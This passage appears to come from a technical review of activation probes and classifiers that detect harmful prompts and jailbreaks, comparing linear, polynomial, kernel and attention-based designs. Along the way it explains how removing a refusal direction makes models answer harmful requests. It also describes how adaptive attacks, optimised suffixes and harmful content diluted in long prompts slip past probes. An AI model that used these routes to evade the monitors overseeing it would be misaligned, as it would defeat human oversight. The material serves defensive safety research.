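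A developer can cut the trained polynomial off after any degree and still have a working probe. Cutting after degree one leaves exactly the original linear probe. When Oldfield and colleagues trained all five degrees together, the shortened versions were unreliable, because that training optimizes only the accuracy of the complete sum.

### Small gains on WildGuardMix

Oldfield and colleagues ran their main experiment on WildGuardMix, which has 1,725 test prompts. They held back a fifth of the training prompts for validation. For each of four open models, they tried two layers and kept the one with the better validation score. They trained polynomials of degree five and rank 64 with five random seeds and averaged the results.

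The paper compares the polynomial with three other probes. The bilinear probe uses products of pairs of entries and has a quarter as many parameters as the polynomial. On Gemma, the MLP has 257 hidden units, which brings it within 300 parameters of the polynomial, so size can't explain a difference between the two. The table gives F1 on the test set, in percent. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

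| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe scored higher than the linear probe on every model, but only by 0.87 points on average. It scored an average of 0.34 points higher than the MLP, and on Llama it scored lower than the much smaller bilinear probe. A 0.87-point rise in accuracy would mean classifying about 15 more of the 1,725 test prompts correctly. Averaging over five seeds reduces the effect of randomness in training, but not the uncertainty from the small test set.

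The gains were larger on the validation prompts, which come from the same pool as the training data. On Qwen, the polynomial probe raised validation F1 from 95.77 to 97.62 but raised test F1 by only 0.04. Much of what the probe learned from the extra terms seems to have been specific to the training pool.

Part of the remaining gain depends on the layer. In the appendix, Oldfield and colleagues compare linear and polynomial probes at six layers of three Llama models. The next table uses the layer with the best validation F1, which is the same for both probes on each model.

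| Model | Layer | Linear, test F1 | Polynomial, test F1 | Gain on test | Gain on validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 82.91 | 83.42 | 0.51 | 3.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 84.62 | 84.78 | 0.16 | 1.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 84.84 | 85.23 | 0.39 | 1.20 |

The main experiment tried only layers 16 and 20 of Llama-3.2-3B, where the polynomial probe gained 1.24 points. Moving the linear probe from layer 16 to layer 12 gains slightly more and adds no parameters. A developer with a disappointing linear probe should therefore try other layers before adding feature products.

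### The larger gains in single categories

Oldfield and colleagues also report improvements of up to 10% over linear probes and up to 6% over MLPs for particular categories of harm on one model, Gemma, at layer 40. Over the whole test set, the F1 scores at that layer were 86.86 for the linear probe, 87.76 for an early-exit MLP (a deeper MLP with a classifier after each layer) and 88.50 for the polynomial. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly in six of the fifteen categories.

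| Category | Linear | Early-exit MLP | Polynomial, degree 2 | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 69.1 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Social stereotypes | 67.1 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 76.3 |
| Assisting fraud | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| Copyright violations | 80.6 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Sexual content | 80.9 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Benign prompts | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

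The largest gains come from very few prompts. The percentages are consistent with a rise from 56 to 64 correct out of 81 for private information, and from 51 to 58 out of 76 for stereotypes. Choosing the largest of fifteen differences after seeing the results also tends to pick gains inflated by chance. The polynomial probe's accuracy on benign prompts stayed the same, so it did not get these gains by flagging more prompts of every kind.

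### Results on other datasets

The best evidence for the polynomial probe comes from ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 real user prompts, about 7% of them toxic. Oldfield and colleagues trained the Gemma probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat without retraining. The polynomial probe caught 82.2% of toxic prompts, compared with 78.7% for the linear probe. Its false positive rate was also lower, at 8.0% instead of 12.5%, which amounts to more than 200 fewer false positives. A different threshold can't explain the result, because both rates improved.

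On OpenAI's moderation dataset, recall rose from 85.4% to 90.0%, but both probes flagged about 32% of the benign texts. Some false positives reflect differences in how datasets label harm. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but the probes were trained on WildGuardMix, which has a stricter standard.

*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three of the same authors, reports less consistent results. It compared linear and MLP probes on four diffusion language models, which draft a whole text at once and refine it over many steps. With activations averaged over those steps, the MLP's F1 was 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than the linear probe's on WildGuardMix, and 3.1 to 11.7 points higher when the probes were trained and tested on ToxicChat.

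The ToxicChat gap probably overstates the benefit of a curved boundary. On three of the four models, the linear probe classified only 90–91% of prompts correctly, while a rule that flagged nothing would get about 93%. The probe's threshold was probably too low for a dataset with so few positives. When Liu and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix and tested on other datasets, the MLP did better than the linear probe in two comparisons and worse in two.

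The threshold of a probe with a curved boundary can also stop being valid when developers update the underlying model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), an MLP probe had this problem, as did a linear probe on the same activations. Resetting the threshold brought both probes' false positive rates back to between half and twice the target in all nine settings.

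### Stopping early when the score is clear

A polynomial probe can act as its own cascade. After each degree, it converts the score so far into a probability and stops if the probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 0.5. At τ = 0.5 every prompt stops after the linear part, and at τ = 0 almost every prompt goes through all five degrees.

In the two-entry example, the linear part gives the prompt at (1, 1) a probability of 0.38. With τ = 0.2, the probe goes on to add the product term, which raises the probability to 0.62. With τ = 0.4, it stops at 0.38 and lets the prompt through without computing the term that would have corrected the mistake.

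Oldfield and colleagues report that with medium to high values of τ, the cascade often performed as well as the full polynomial and used "only slightly more" parameters per prompt than the linear probe. The full polynomial has 257 times as many parameters as the linear probe, so the higher-degree terms can account for most of the average even when few prompts use them. If 1% of prompts went through all five degrees and the rest stopped after the linear probe, the average would be about 19,100 parameters per prompt, which is more than three times the linear probe's count and 1.4% of the full polynomial's.

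Liu and colleagues built a similar cascade from two separate probes. A linear probe scores every refinement step, and prompts with many scores close to its boundary go to an MLP or an attention-based probe trained only on hard cases. On one model, this cut the average number of parameters used per prompt by a factor of four to seven, which means between one in seven and one in four prompts reached the second probe. Among the prompts near the boundary on WildGuardMix, 64–88% were adversarial, compared with 47% of the whole dataset.

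Their cascade with an MLP as the second probe was also more accurate than the linear probe, by 1.9 to 4.0 points on WildGuardMix. Applying an MLP to every prompt gave a smaller improvement. Training the second probe on difficult prompts helped about as much as sending it only difficult prompts, and doing both helped most.

Early exit inside a probe saves little compute, though. The full polynomial has about 0.005% as many parameters as Gemma, and it runs only once per prompt because it reads an averaged activation. Cascades like Anthropic's save far more, because their second stage is a language model.

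### Pairs of neurons are not pairs of features

Since the quadratic part is a sum of products, a developer can calculate exactly how much any two entries (which Oldfield and colleagues call neurons) added to a score. For entries i and j, the contribution is

2 × (λ₁u₁ᵢu₁ⱼ + … + λ_Ru_Rᵢu_Rⱼ) × zᵢzⱼ

where u₁ᵢ is entry i of the direction u₁. The worked case in the study is a plain request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, which scored 18.11 at degree two. Entry 4830 together with entry 2483 raised the score by 0.005, as it did together with entry 4916. With entry 1960, it lowered the score by 0.002.

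These are among the largest contributions, yet even 0.005 is only about 0.03% of the total. Gemma's activations have more than 14 million pairs of distinct entries, so no short list of pairs explains the probe's classification. The pairs also don't correspond to recognisable ideas. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are dense and hard for people to interpret.

The pairs also depend on the choice of axes. If we describe the same activations along the axes z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the product z₁z₂ becomes a difference of two squares, with no product term. The probe still gives every prompt the same score, but the interaction has disappeared. So the attribution correctly describes the probe's arithmetic, but it doesn't show that Gemma combines two features.

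A more informative analysis would try to interpret the directions u, or apply the polynomial to the features of a sparse autoencoder, as Oldfield and colleagues suggest. It would also use a prompt on which the products change the probe's classification. A plain bomb request is a poor choice because a linear probe can probably detect it without them.

### Whether the gains come from conjunctions

Multiplying two features is the natural way to detect that both are present, so the conjunction account predicts that adding products will improve the probe. But the conjunction in that account was "harmful and not refused", and WildGuardMix labels a request as harmful whether or not the model refuses it. So the experiment can only provide evidence about combinations within the request itself, such as asking for an address and naming a private person.

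The private-information results fit that idea quite well. Adding the quadratic terms accounts for six of the eight extra prompts that the polynomial got right, as expected if pairs of features matter. For stereotypes, the quadratic terms account for only one of the seven extra prompts. The other six came from higher-degree terms, which suggests either more complicated combinations of features or noise, and there are too few prompts to tell which.

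Other explanations fit equally well. A squared term can curve the boundary along a single direction without combining features. That would have been enough to detect the hidden "country" feature in BlueDot's puzzle, which depended on distance from zero along one axis. Extra capacity may also help, since the MLP, which doesn't multiply entries together, gained an average of 0.53 points over the linear probe. The polynomial probe's remaining 0.34-point lead over the MLP might come from multiplying entries or from its step-by-step training.

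A much smaller probe would test the conjunction account more directly. A developer could take two known features, such as the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found, and train one linear probe on their strengths, A and B, and a second probe on A, B and their product AB. If the second probe did better, extra capacity would be an unlikely explanation, because it has only one more parameter. The labels would have to record whether each attack succeeded.

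### Attacks and false alarms the study did not test

No experiment in the main text or appendices holds out a family of jailbreaks during training. The closest test is transfer to other datasets, but ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set mostly test a change in style and labelling. The 200 HarmBench requests are undisguised, and the linear probe already caught 99% of them.

The category breakdown is by topic, not attack method, and results can differ greatly between kinds of attack. Fomin found that an activation probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks while a dedicated guard model caught 28.9%, at similar false positive rates. On plain harmful requests, the probe caught 64.7% and the guard model 97.4%. An overall F1 for the polynomial probe could hide a similar difference between jailbreaks and plain requests.

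All the F1 scores use a probability threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the polynomial on Gemma's layer 40 flagged 6.5% of the benign test prompts, 65 times the 0.1% limit that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set for Anthropic's probes. An advantage at 6.5% may not hold at 0.1%, because the threshold there depends on the few benign prompts with the highest scores, and high powers can make those scores extreme.

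Linear probes also do badly on hard negatives, which are benign prompts that sound harmful. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts. Products of features could plausibly help, because whether an alarming word is dangerous depends on its context.

Finally, Oldfield and colleagues did not test the probe against adaptive attacks, which matters most for the version with early exit. The adaptive attack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* lowered a probe's scores so far that all 300 attacked prompts scored well below the threshold. If an attacker can do the same to the linear part of a polynomial probe, the probe will classify the prompt as harmless and stop after degree one, without computing the products.

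## Refusal as one direction or several, and detectors built on both

Oldfield and colleagues' probe learns during training which directions to multiply together. Researchers can also build a detector around a direction already known to control refusal. How well a linear detector of this kind works depends on how much information about harm lies outside that direction, and in what form.

### Finding the refusal direction

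Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation for harmful instructions − mean activation for harmless instructions

They did this at every layer and every template token after the instruction. From these candidates, they kept the one that best switched refusal on and off for a second set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

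To remove the direction from an activation x, they computed

new x = x − (x·r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. For example, with x = (2, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), x·r̂ is 2 and the new activation is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. They did this at every layer and token, so the model could never use the direction. To add the direction, they simply added r to the activations at one layer.

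The 13 open chat models in the study had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the refusal direction made them refuse far less often and give harmful answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

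The direction did not fully control refusal in every model. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but with only 22.6% when it had the default system prompt.

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model, and Arditi and colleagues note that it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal. They compared harmful with harmless instructions, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't, so the two methods label a harmful request differently if the model answers it. Zhao and colleagues' results show that the activations can also represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

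### Three claims about one direction

Discussions of the refusal direction often run together three claims:

- One direction can change a model's behaviour.
- One direction can detect harm.
- All the relevant information lies on one direction.

Arditi and colleagues' interventions support the claim about behaviour. But a direction that controls refusal can be a poor detector of jailbreaks. When they added an optimised nonsense suffix to harmful instructions on Qwen 1.8B, the activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The attack worked, and a detector that read only this direction would have missed it. (They tested one suffix on one model.)

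A direction can also be useful for detecting harm even if it doesn't affect the model's behavior, because detection requires only a correlation. Even when one direction detects harm well, the rest of the activations may contain more information about it. A researcher can test this by removing the direction and training a new probe on what is left.

### Several directions that control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. A third term in the loss penalized changes to the model's answers to harmless requests when they removed the vector.

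They then looked for whole sets of directions with these properties. Each set is a cone, which contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …

where the b's are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although many directions in the larger cones worked poorly. Larger Qwen models seemed to support cones of higher dimension than smaller ones.

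Removing b₁ alone can stop a model from refusing even when b₂ is still there, partly because perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing one at an early layer changes what the later layers compute, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that this weakened the other direction in those layers. They therefore searched for directions that stay equally strong at every layer when the others are removed. They found several, though each new one was less effective. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together jailbroke the model more often than removing the difference of means.

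So refusal seems to depend on more than one mechanism. Those mechanisms may differ more than the search suggests, because every direction had to produce the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues generated using the difference-of-means direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of unclear requests. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of features that the categories share, and says each category's own features mostly affect the style of the refusal.

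*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) cites *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models: A Nonlinear Perspective* (Hildebrandt et al., 2025) as evidence that refusal is non-linear, which is a different claim from refusal having several directions. Even so, a flat boundary can separate two groups that each have a curved shape. For example, if harmful prompts lie at (−2, 3), (0, 5) and (2, 3) and harmless ones at (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 0), both groups form an arch, but a horizontal line at height 2.5 separates them perfectly.

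### Adding directions or thresholding each one

Using several directions doesn't require a non-linear probe. A linear probe can add up the readings along each direction and apply one threshold to the total, as with the "or" of several features, but it can't apply a separate threshold to each direction.

How much this weakens a detector depends on whether different kinds of harm have anything in common. Suppose a detector has to catch ten kinds of harm, each with its own direction. A harmful prompt has strength 1 along one of the directions, a harmless prompt has strength 0 along all ten, and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding the ten readings raises the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63.

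| Detector | False positives | Missed harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten readings above 1.4 | 1.3% | 74% |
| Any of ten readings above 0.6 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| One shared reading above 0.445 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Separate thresholds have a large advantage in the first two rows. The last row covers a case where all ten kinds of harm also share a direction, along which every harmful prompt has strength 1. A linear probe that reads this direction does better than ten separate thresholds because it has only one source of noise.

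### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of a shared direction. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that best account for a set of vectors, to the probes' 55 weight vectors. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length.

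This is compatible with each kind of harm having its own direction. Suppose each of the 55 weight vectors is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 0.2, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. The total squared length is 55 × 1.04 = 57.2, and the strongest direction accounts for 55.04 of it, or 96%, so the set would pass the 95% test despite having 55 private directions.

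Some of the shared direction may also come from the harmless examples. All 55 probes used harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so any difference in style between those prompts and the harmful ones could appear in every probe.

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe for the same kind of harm. The new probes were accurate too, so no single direction held all the information. But the evidence is thin, because each probe was trained on only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts.

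They combined the 55 probabilities into one verdict by taking the highest, which amounts to giving each kind of harm its own threshold. The combined detector's accuracy averaged 0.65 on harmful requests and maths problems from other datasets, compared with 0.90 for the individual probes on their own test data. They did not train a single linear probe on all 55 kinds together, so it's unclear whether the separate thresholds helped.

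### Linear detection on twelve models

The best recent evidence for a single direction comes from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026). The study compared six ways of fitting a direction on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" chat model, whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction.

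Three of the six methods learn from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

- The mean difference is the same calculation that Arditi and colleagues used.
- Soft-AUC starts from the mean difference and adjusts it so that harmful prompts outscore harmless ones in as many pairs as possible. Each pair contributes sigmoid(harmful score − harmless score), so a lead of 2 counts as 0.88 and a deficit of 2 as 0.12.
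- The angle method scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and a fitted direction. It ignores the activation's length, so its boundary is a cone and not a flat surface.

The other three use no harmful examples. They are based on the main direction of variation among harmless prompts, the angle from the average harmless prompt, and a random direction.

| Method | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
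|---|---|---|
| Soft-AUC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Mean difference | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| The three methods without harmful examples | below 0.78 | below 5% |

The mean difference and Soft-AUC differ by 0.007 in AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, one detects nine percentage points more harmful prompts than the other. The difference in detection rate can be larger when a direction is moved between models. When Llorente-Saguer used the direction from the base version of Gemma-3 on the chat version, AUROC was still 0.922, but the detection rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction. Detection rates at a 1% false positive rate are imprecise, because 1% of the 750 harmless test prompts is only seven or eight prompts.

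AUROC on the abliterated models, which had the direction that controls refusal removed, was within 0.003 of AUROC on the ordinary chat models. Harm was therefore just as easy to detect without that direction, which is strong evidence that refusal and harm are not the same direction.

The study also tested whether anything useful remained after removing the detection direction. In the main experiments, each entry of a prompt's activation was its highest value across all tokens. After the direction was removed from these activations, a newly fitted linear detector had an average AUROC of 0.598 on the chat models. The same procedure at the last token of the chat template gave an AUROC of 0.780, so the amount of linear information outside the detection direction depends on which tokens the developer reads. The highest-value and last-token directions were about 73° apart, and removing the last-token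 direction changed the AUROC of detection from the highest values by at most 0.02.

Reading the last template token worked best on the four chat models, with an average detection rate of 90.8% at 1% false positives. The dedicated safety classifiers WildGuard (7B parameters) and Llama Guard 3 (8B) caught more, at 99.6% and 93.2%, while ShieldGemma (9B) caught 30.4%.

These results cover only plain requests in English. Llorente-Saguer did not test disguised prompts and names adversarial input as the most likely weak point of linear detection. The harmful training prompts also all ended in a full stop, while the harmless ones almost never did, so punctuation alone separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99 until Llorente-Saguer removed it.

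### One linear classifier for each domain

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) tested linear classifiers on a wider range of harms in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. For each layer, they computed a direction by linear discriminant analysis, which starts from the difference between the class means and gives less weight to directions along which prompts of the same class vary a lot. They picked the layer whose direction best separated 100 validation prompts, then trained a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine on that layer's activations for 500 prompts.

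The logistic regression on Llama-3.2-3B had an F1 of 0.990 for finance and 0.978 for law. Its F1 was lower for social media (0.80–0.83), prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions (0.878), and implicit hate speech (0.749). A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced test set.

The "single direction" in the title is one direction per domain, because Ermellino and colleagues trained a new classifier for each domain and language. Each classifier learned from 500 examples of its domain, which gave it an advantage over the ready-made safety models in the comparison. Granite Guardian, the best of these models on finance, had an F1 of 0.875. The results are good evidence that a few hundred examples are enough to fit a linear classifier to a known policy, but they don't show that one classifier could cover all the policies.

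Ermellino and colleagues also claim that their direction plays a causal role, but their test could hardly have failed. They scaled the probe's weight vector w to unit length, subtracted α times the result from unsafe activations, and ran the probe again to see if its classification changed. This subtraction lowers the score by exactly α|w|, where |w| is the length of w. A score of 6 with |w| = 2 becomes −2 at α = 4, so the classification flips regardless of how the model uses the direction. Subtracting a random vector has almost no effect because, in 3,000 dimensions, its cosine similarity with w is typically about 0.02. Arditi and colleagues' test was informative because they looked at the model's answers.

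Detection was weakest for subtle harm. Ermellino and colleagues suggest that a single direction captures only part of it and that detecting it may require non-linear methods. They did not test any such method, so the low scores could equally reflect ambiguous labels or information missing from the activations of these small models.

### How AlignTree combines projections, kernels and trees

AlignTree, the detector that Goren and colleagues built, uses the refusal direction and non-linear classifiers together. It has three parts.

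AlignTree projects the final token's activation at every layer onto the refusal direction, which Goren and colleagues computed using Arditi and colleagues' method. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 32 numbers per prompt.

**Support vector machines.** A support vector machine (SVM) places its boundary so that the margin between the two classes is as wide as possible. A linear SVM has a flat boundary. AlignTree uses a radial-basis kernel, which measures how similar two activations are from the distance between them:

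similarity = exp(−γ × distance²)

The SVM's score is a weighted sum of a new prompt's similarities to training prompts, with positive weights for harmful ones and negative weights for harmless ones, plus a constant. With γ = 1, a harmful example at distance 0.5 has a similarity of 0.78 and a harmless one at distance 1.5 has 0.11. With equal weights of 1 and no constant, the score is 0.67 and the SVM classifies the prompt as harmful. The boundary can bend around any cluster of examples. But far from all the training prompts, every similarity is close to 0 and the score is close to the constant, so an unfamiliar jailbreak gets nearly the same score as any other unfamiliar text.

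Goren and colleagues trained a separate SVM for each layer at each of eight token positions, the first three and last five of the prompt. They kept the most accurate SVMs, half as many as the model has layers, and converted their scores to probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means training 256 SVMs and keeping 16.

A decision tree classifies a prompt through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the projection at layer 14 is above 3 and, if so, whether the SVM at layer 20 gives more than 0.4. Each feature can therefore have its own threshold, and a tree can require two conditions at once. A random forest averages many trees trained on different samples of the data. AlignTree uses a forest of 50 trees, each at most six tests deep. Because each test uses only one number, a tree would work poorly on raw activations, where no single entry has a built-in meaning. The projections and SVM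 probabilities are much better suited to it.

Goren and colleagues wanted few false alarms, so they chose the final threshold using a version of F1 that favours precision over recall. This metric gives a score of 0.87 when precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.5, but only 0.51 when those values are swapped.

### What AlignTree's curved kernels add

AlignTree lowered the success rate of most kinds of attack. On prompts from PAIR, a method in which one language model rewrites requests until another complies, the success rate fell from 51% to 6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 14% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 10% on Gemma-3-12B. However, the forest was trained on other PAIR prompts. The next table gives attack success rates in percent for AlignTree and three versions with parts removed or replaced, on two attack sets from outside the training data, MalwareGen (requests for malicious code) and PromptInject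 (prompts that tell the model to ignore its instructions).

| Model and attack | No defence | Projections only | Curved SVMs only | Projections and linear SVMs | AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MalwareGen | 91 | 89 | 33 | 61 | 4 |
| Qwen, PromptInject | 50 | 52 | 46 | 43 | 41 |
| Llama, MalwareGen | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, PromptInject | 43 | 44 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemma, MalwareGen | 24 | 21 | 26 | 8 | 10 |
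| Gemma, PromptInject | 50 | 54 | 37 | 29 | 40 |

Projections onto the refusal direction alone were nearly useless. Adding projections onto several other refusal directions cut the success rate of MalwareGen on Qwen from 89% to 29% without an SVM, but raised it slightly on Gemma.

The last two columns differ only in the kernel. Over the six rows, the success rate averages 27.7% with linear SVMs and 19.7% with curved ones. The whole advantage comes from MalwareGen on Qwen. Without that row, the linear version averages 21.0% and the curved one 22.8%. Goren and colleagues prefer the curved version because it is more consistent, and report similar patterns across nine models.

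Differences of a few points mean little here. A defence that only blocks prompts can't make an attack succeed more often, yet several success rates are up to four points higher than with no defence, presumably because the answers or the grading varied. The gap between 29% and 40% on Gemma is harder to attribute to such variation.

Even the version of AlignTree with linear SVMs is a non-linear detector, because it passes their probabilities to a random forest. The study doesn't compare AlignTree with an ordinary linear probe trained on the same prompts, so we can't tell from it how much of AlignTree's success depends on non-linearity.

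AlignTree caused no extra refusals on four sets of ordinary questions about science, physical objects and social situations. Qwen and Gemma refused none of them, and Llama refused at most 5% of any set, no more than it did without a defence. These questions don't sound dangerous, so the results are weak evidence of how AlignTree handles hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

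### Forests and kernels on compressed activations

Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, did compare linear classifiers with kernels and forests on the same inputs. They used GPT-J, an older open model, and Mamba-2, which replaces attention with a component called a mixer. For each layer, they stacked the activations of all prompts into a three-dimensional block of numbers, indexed by token, activation entry and prompt. They then approximated the block as a sum of simple patterns:

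value at (token, entry, prompt) ≈ a₁(token) × b₁(entry) × c₁(prompt) + a₂(token) × b₂(entry) × c₂(prompt) + …

The numbers c₁, c₂ and so on measure how strongly each pattern appears in a prompt, and the four classifiers used only these numbers as input. The table gives some of the F1 scores, in percent.

| Activations | Random forest | Curved SVM | Linear SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
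| GPT-J attention, layer 16 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-J layer output, layer 5 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J layer output, layer 27 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Mamba-2 mixer, layer 32 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mamba-2 block output, layer 62 | 86.7 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 88.0 |

On GPT-J's attention outputs, the forest does far better than the other classifiers, perhaps because of the scale of the inputs. A tree gives the same result when every value of a feature is divided by a thousand, whereas SVMs and regularised logistic regression can fail to use very small features unless the developer rescales them. A need for curved boundaries is unlikely to be the reason, because the non-linear SVM does no better than the linear classifiers. At layer 5 of GPT-J, both non-linear methods do beat both linear ones, though none of the four does well.

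The study is small, with 240 prompts for GPT-J and 400 for Mamba-2. It computed the patterns from all the prompts before splitting them into training and test sets, whereas a working detector would have to fit new prompts to patterns it had already learned. If a developer can choose the layer, the four classifiers perform similarly. On GPT-J, the best linear result is 93.3 and the best forest result is 94.5. On Mamba-2, the best linear result is 93.0 and the best result from any classifier is 94.2.

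## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and the role of token aggregation

In Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, the method of combining thousands of tokens into one score mattered much more than the choice of classifier did at the best layers of GPT-J and Mamba-2. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its public deployment of Gemini. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because a request to attack a server can look much like a request to defend one, and both resemble ordinary coding questions.

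### Training on short prompts and testing on long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe on activations from the middle layer for about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them single short prompts. They set the thresholds on other short attacks and on ordinary benign prompts that had nothing to do with coding. The test set has nine parts, four benign and five harmful:

- ordinary coding prompts, both short and padded with public code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens
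- hard negatives, both short (such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked) and in the form of long conversations about security that never turn malicious
- attacks that are short, that emerge over several turns, or that sit before, after or inside a very long body of code
- known jailbreaks applied to the short attacks
- stories that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote around the short attacks to disguise them

The training data has no very long prompts because their activations don't fit in the memory of Google's chips. When Kramár and colleagues trained one probe on long prompts anyway, it cost 22 times as much.

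They summarise the results in one weighted error:

total error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

The error weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. On the two validation sets, the weighted error is (50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate)/55. A threshold that flags 0.2% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks has an error of 1.27%. A looser threshold that flags 1% and misses 6% has an error of 1.45%, so the stricter one is better by this measure even though it misses twice as many attacks.

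Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times with different random starting weights (seeds) and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

### Ten harmful tokens among 100,000

A linear probe that averages over tokens is badly suited to long prompts. Suppose each harmful token scores 10, each harmless token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A prompt with ten tokens of each kind averages 4.5, so the probe flags it. If the same ten harmful tokens appear among 100,000, the average is

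(10 × 10 + 99,990 × (−1)) / 100,000 = −0.9989

A completely harmless prompt scores −1. The harmful tokens raise the average by only 0.0011, a change that ordinary differences between harmless prompts would easily hide. Each harmful token would need a score of about 10,000 to bring the average above 0.

Kramár and colleagues compared several ways around this. The simplest is Anthropic's moving-average probe, which keeps the linear weights and takes the highest value of a running average. The others first pass the activation x at each token through a small MLP with two layers of 100 units:

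y = MLP(x)

They then differ in how they combine the y's.

**Attention.** An attention probe learns two vectors, q and v. The value v·y is the token's score, and q·y determines how much that score counts:

score = sum of exp(q·y) × (v·y) / sum of exp(q·y)

A probe with several heads repeats this with different q's and v's and adds the results. As each token arrives, a head updates only its current average and the logarithm of the sum of the weights, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to prompt length.

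Attention reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it. Let q·y be 5 for the harmful tokens above and 0 for the rest, with v·y as before. In the 20-token prompt, the harmful tokens get 99.3% of the weight and the score is 9.9. In a 100,000-token prompt, they get 1.5% and the score is −0.84, so the probe misses the attack. Raising q·y to 10 would give them 69% of the weight and a score of 6.6. But a probe trained on short prompts is unlikely to learn such a large value, because 5 is already enough to classify those prompts correctly.

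**MultiMax.** A MultiMax probe takes the highest value for each head and adds these up:

score = max(v₁·y) + max(v₂·y) + …

Harmless tokens can no longer dilute the signal, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

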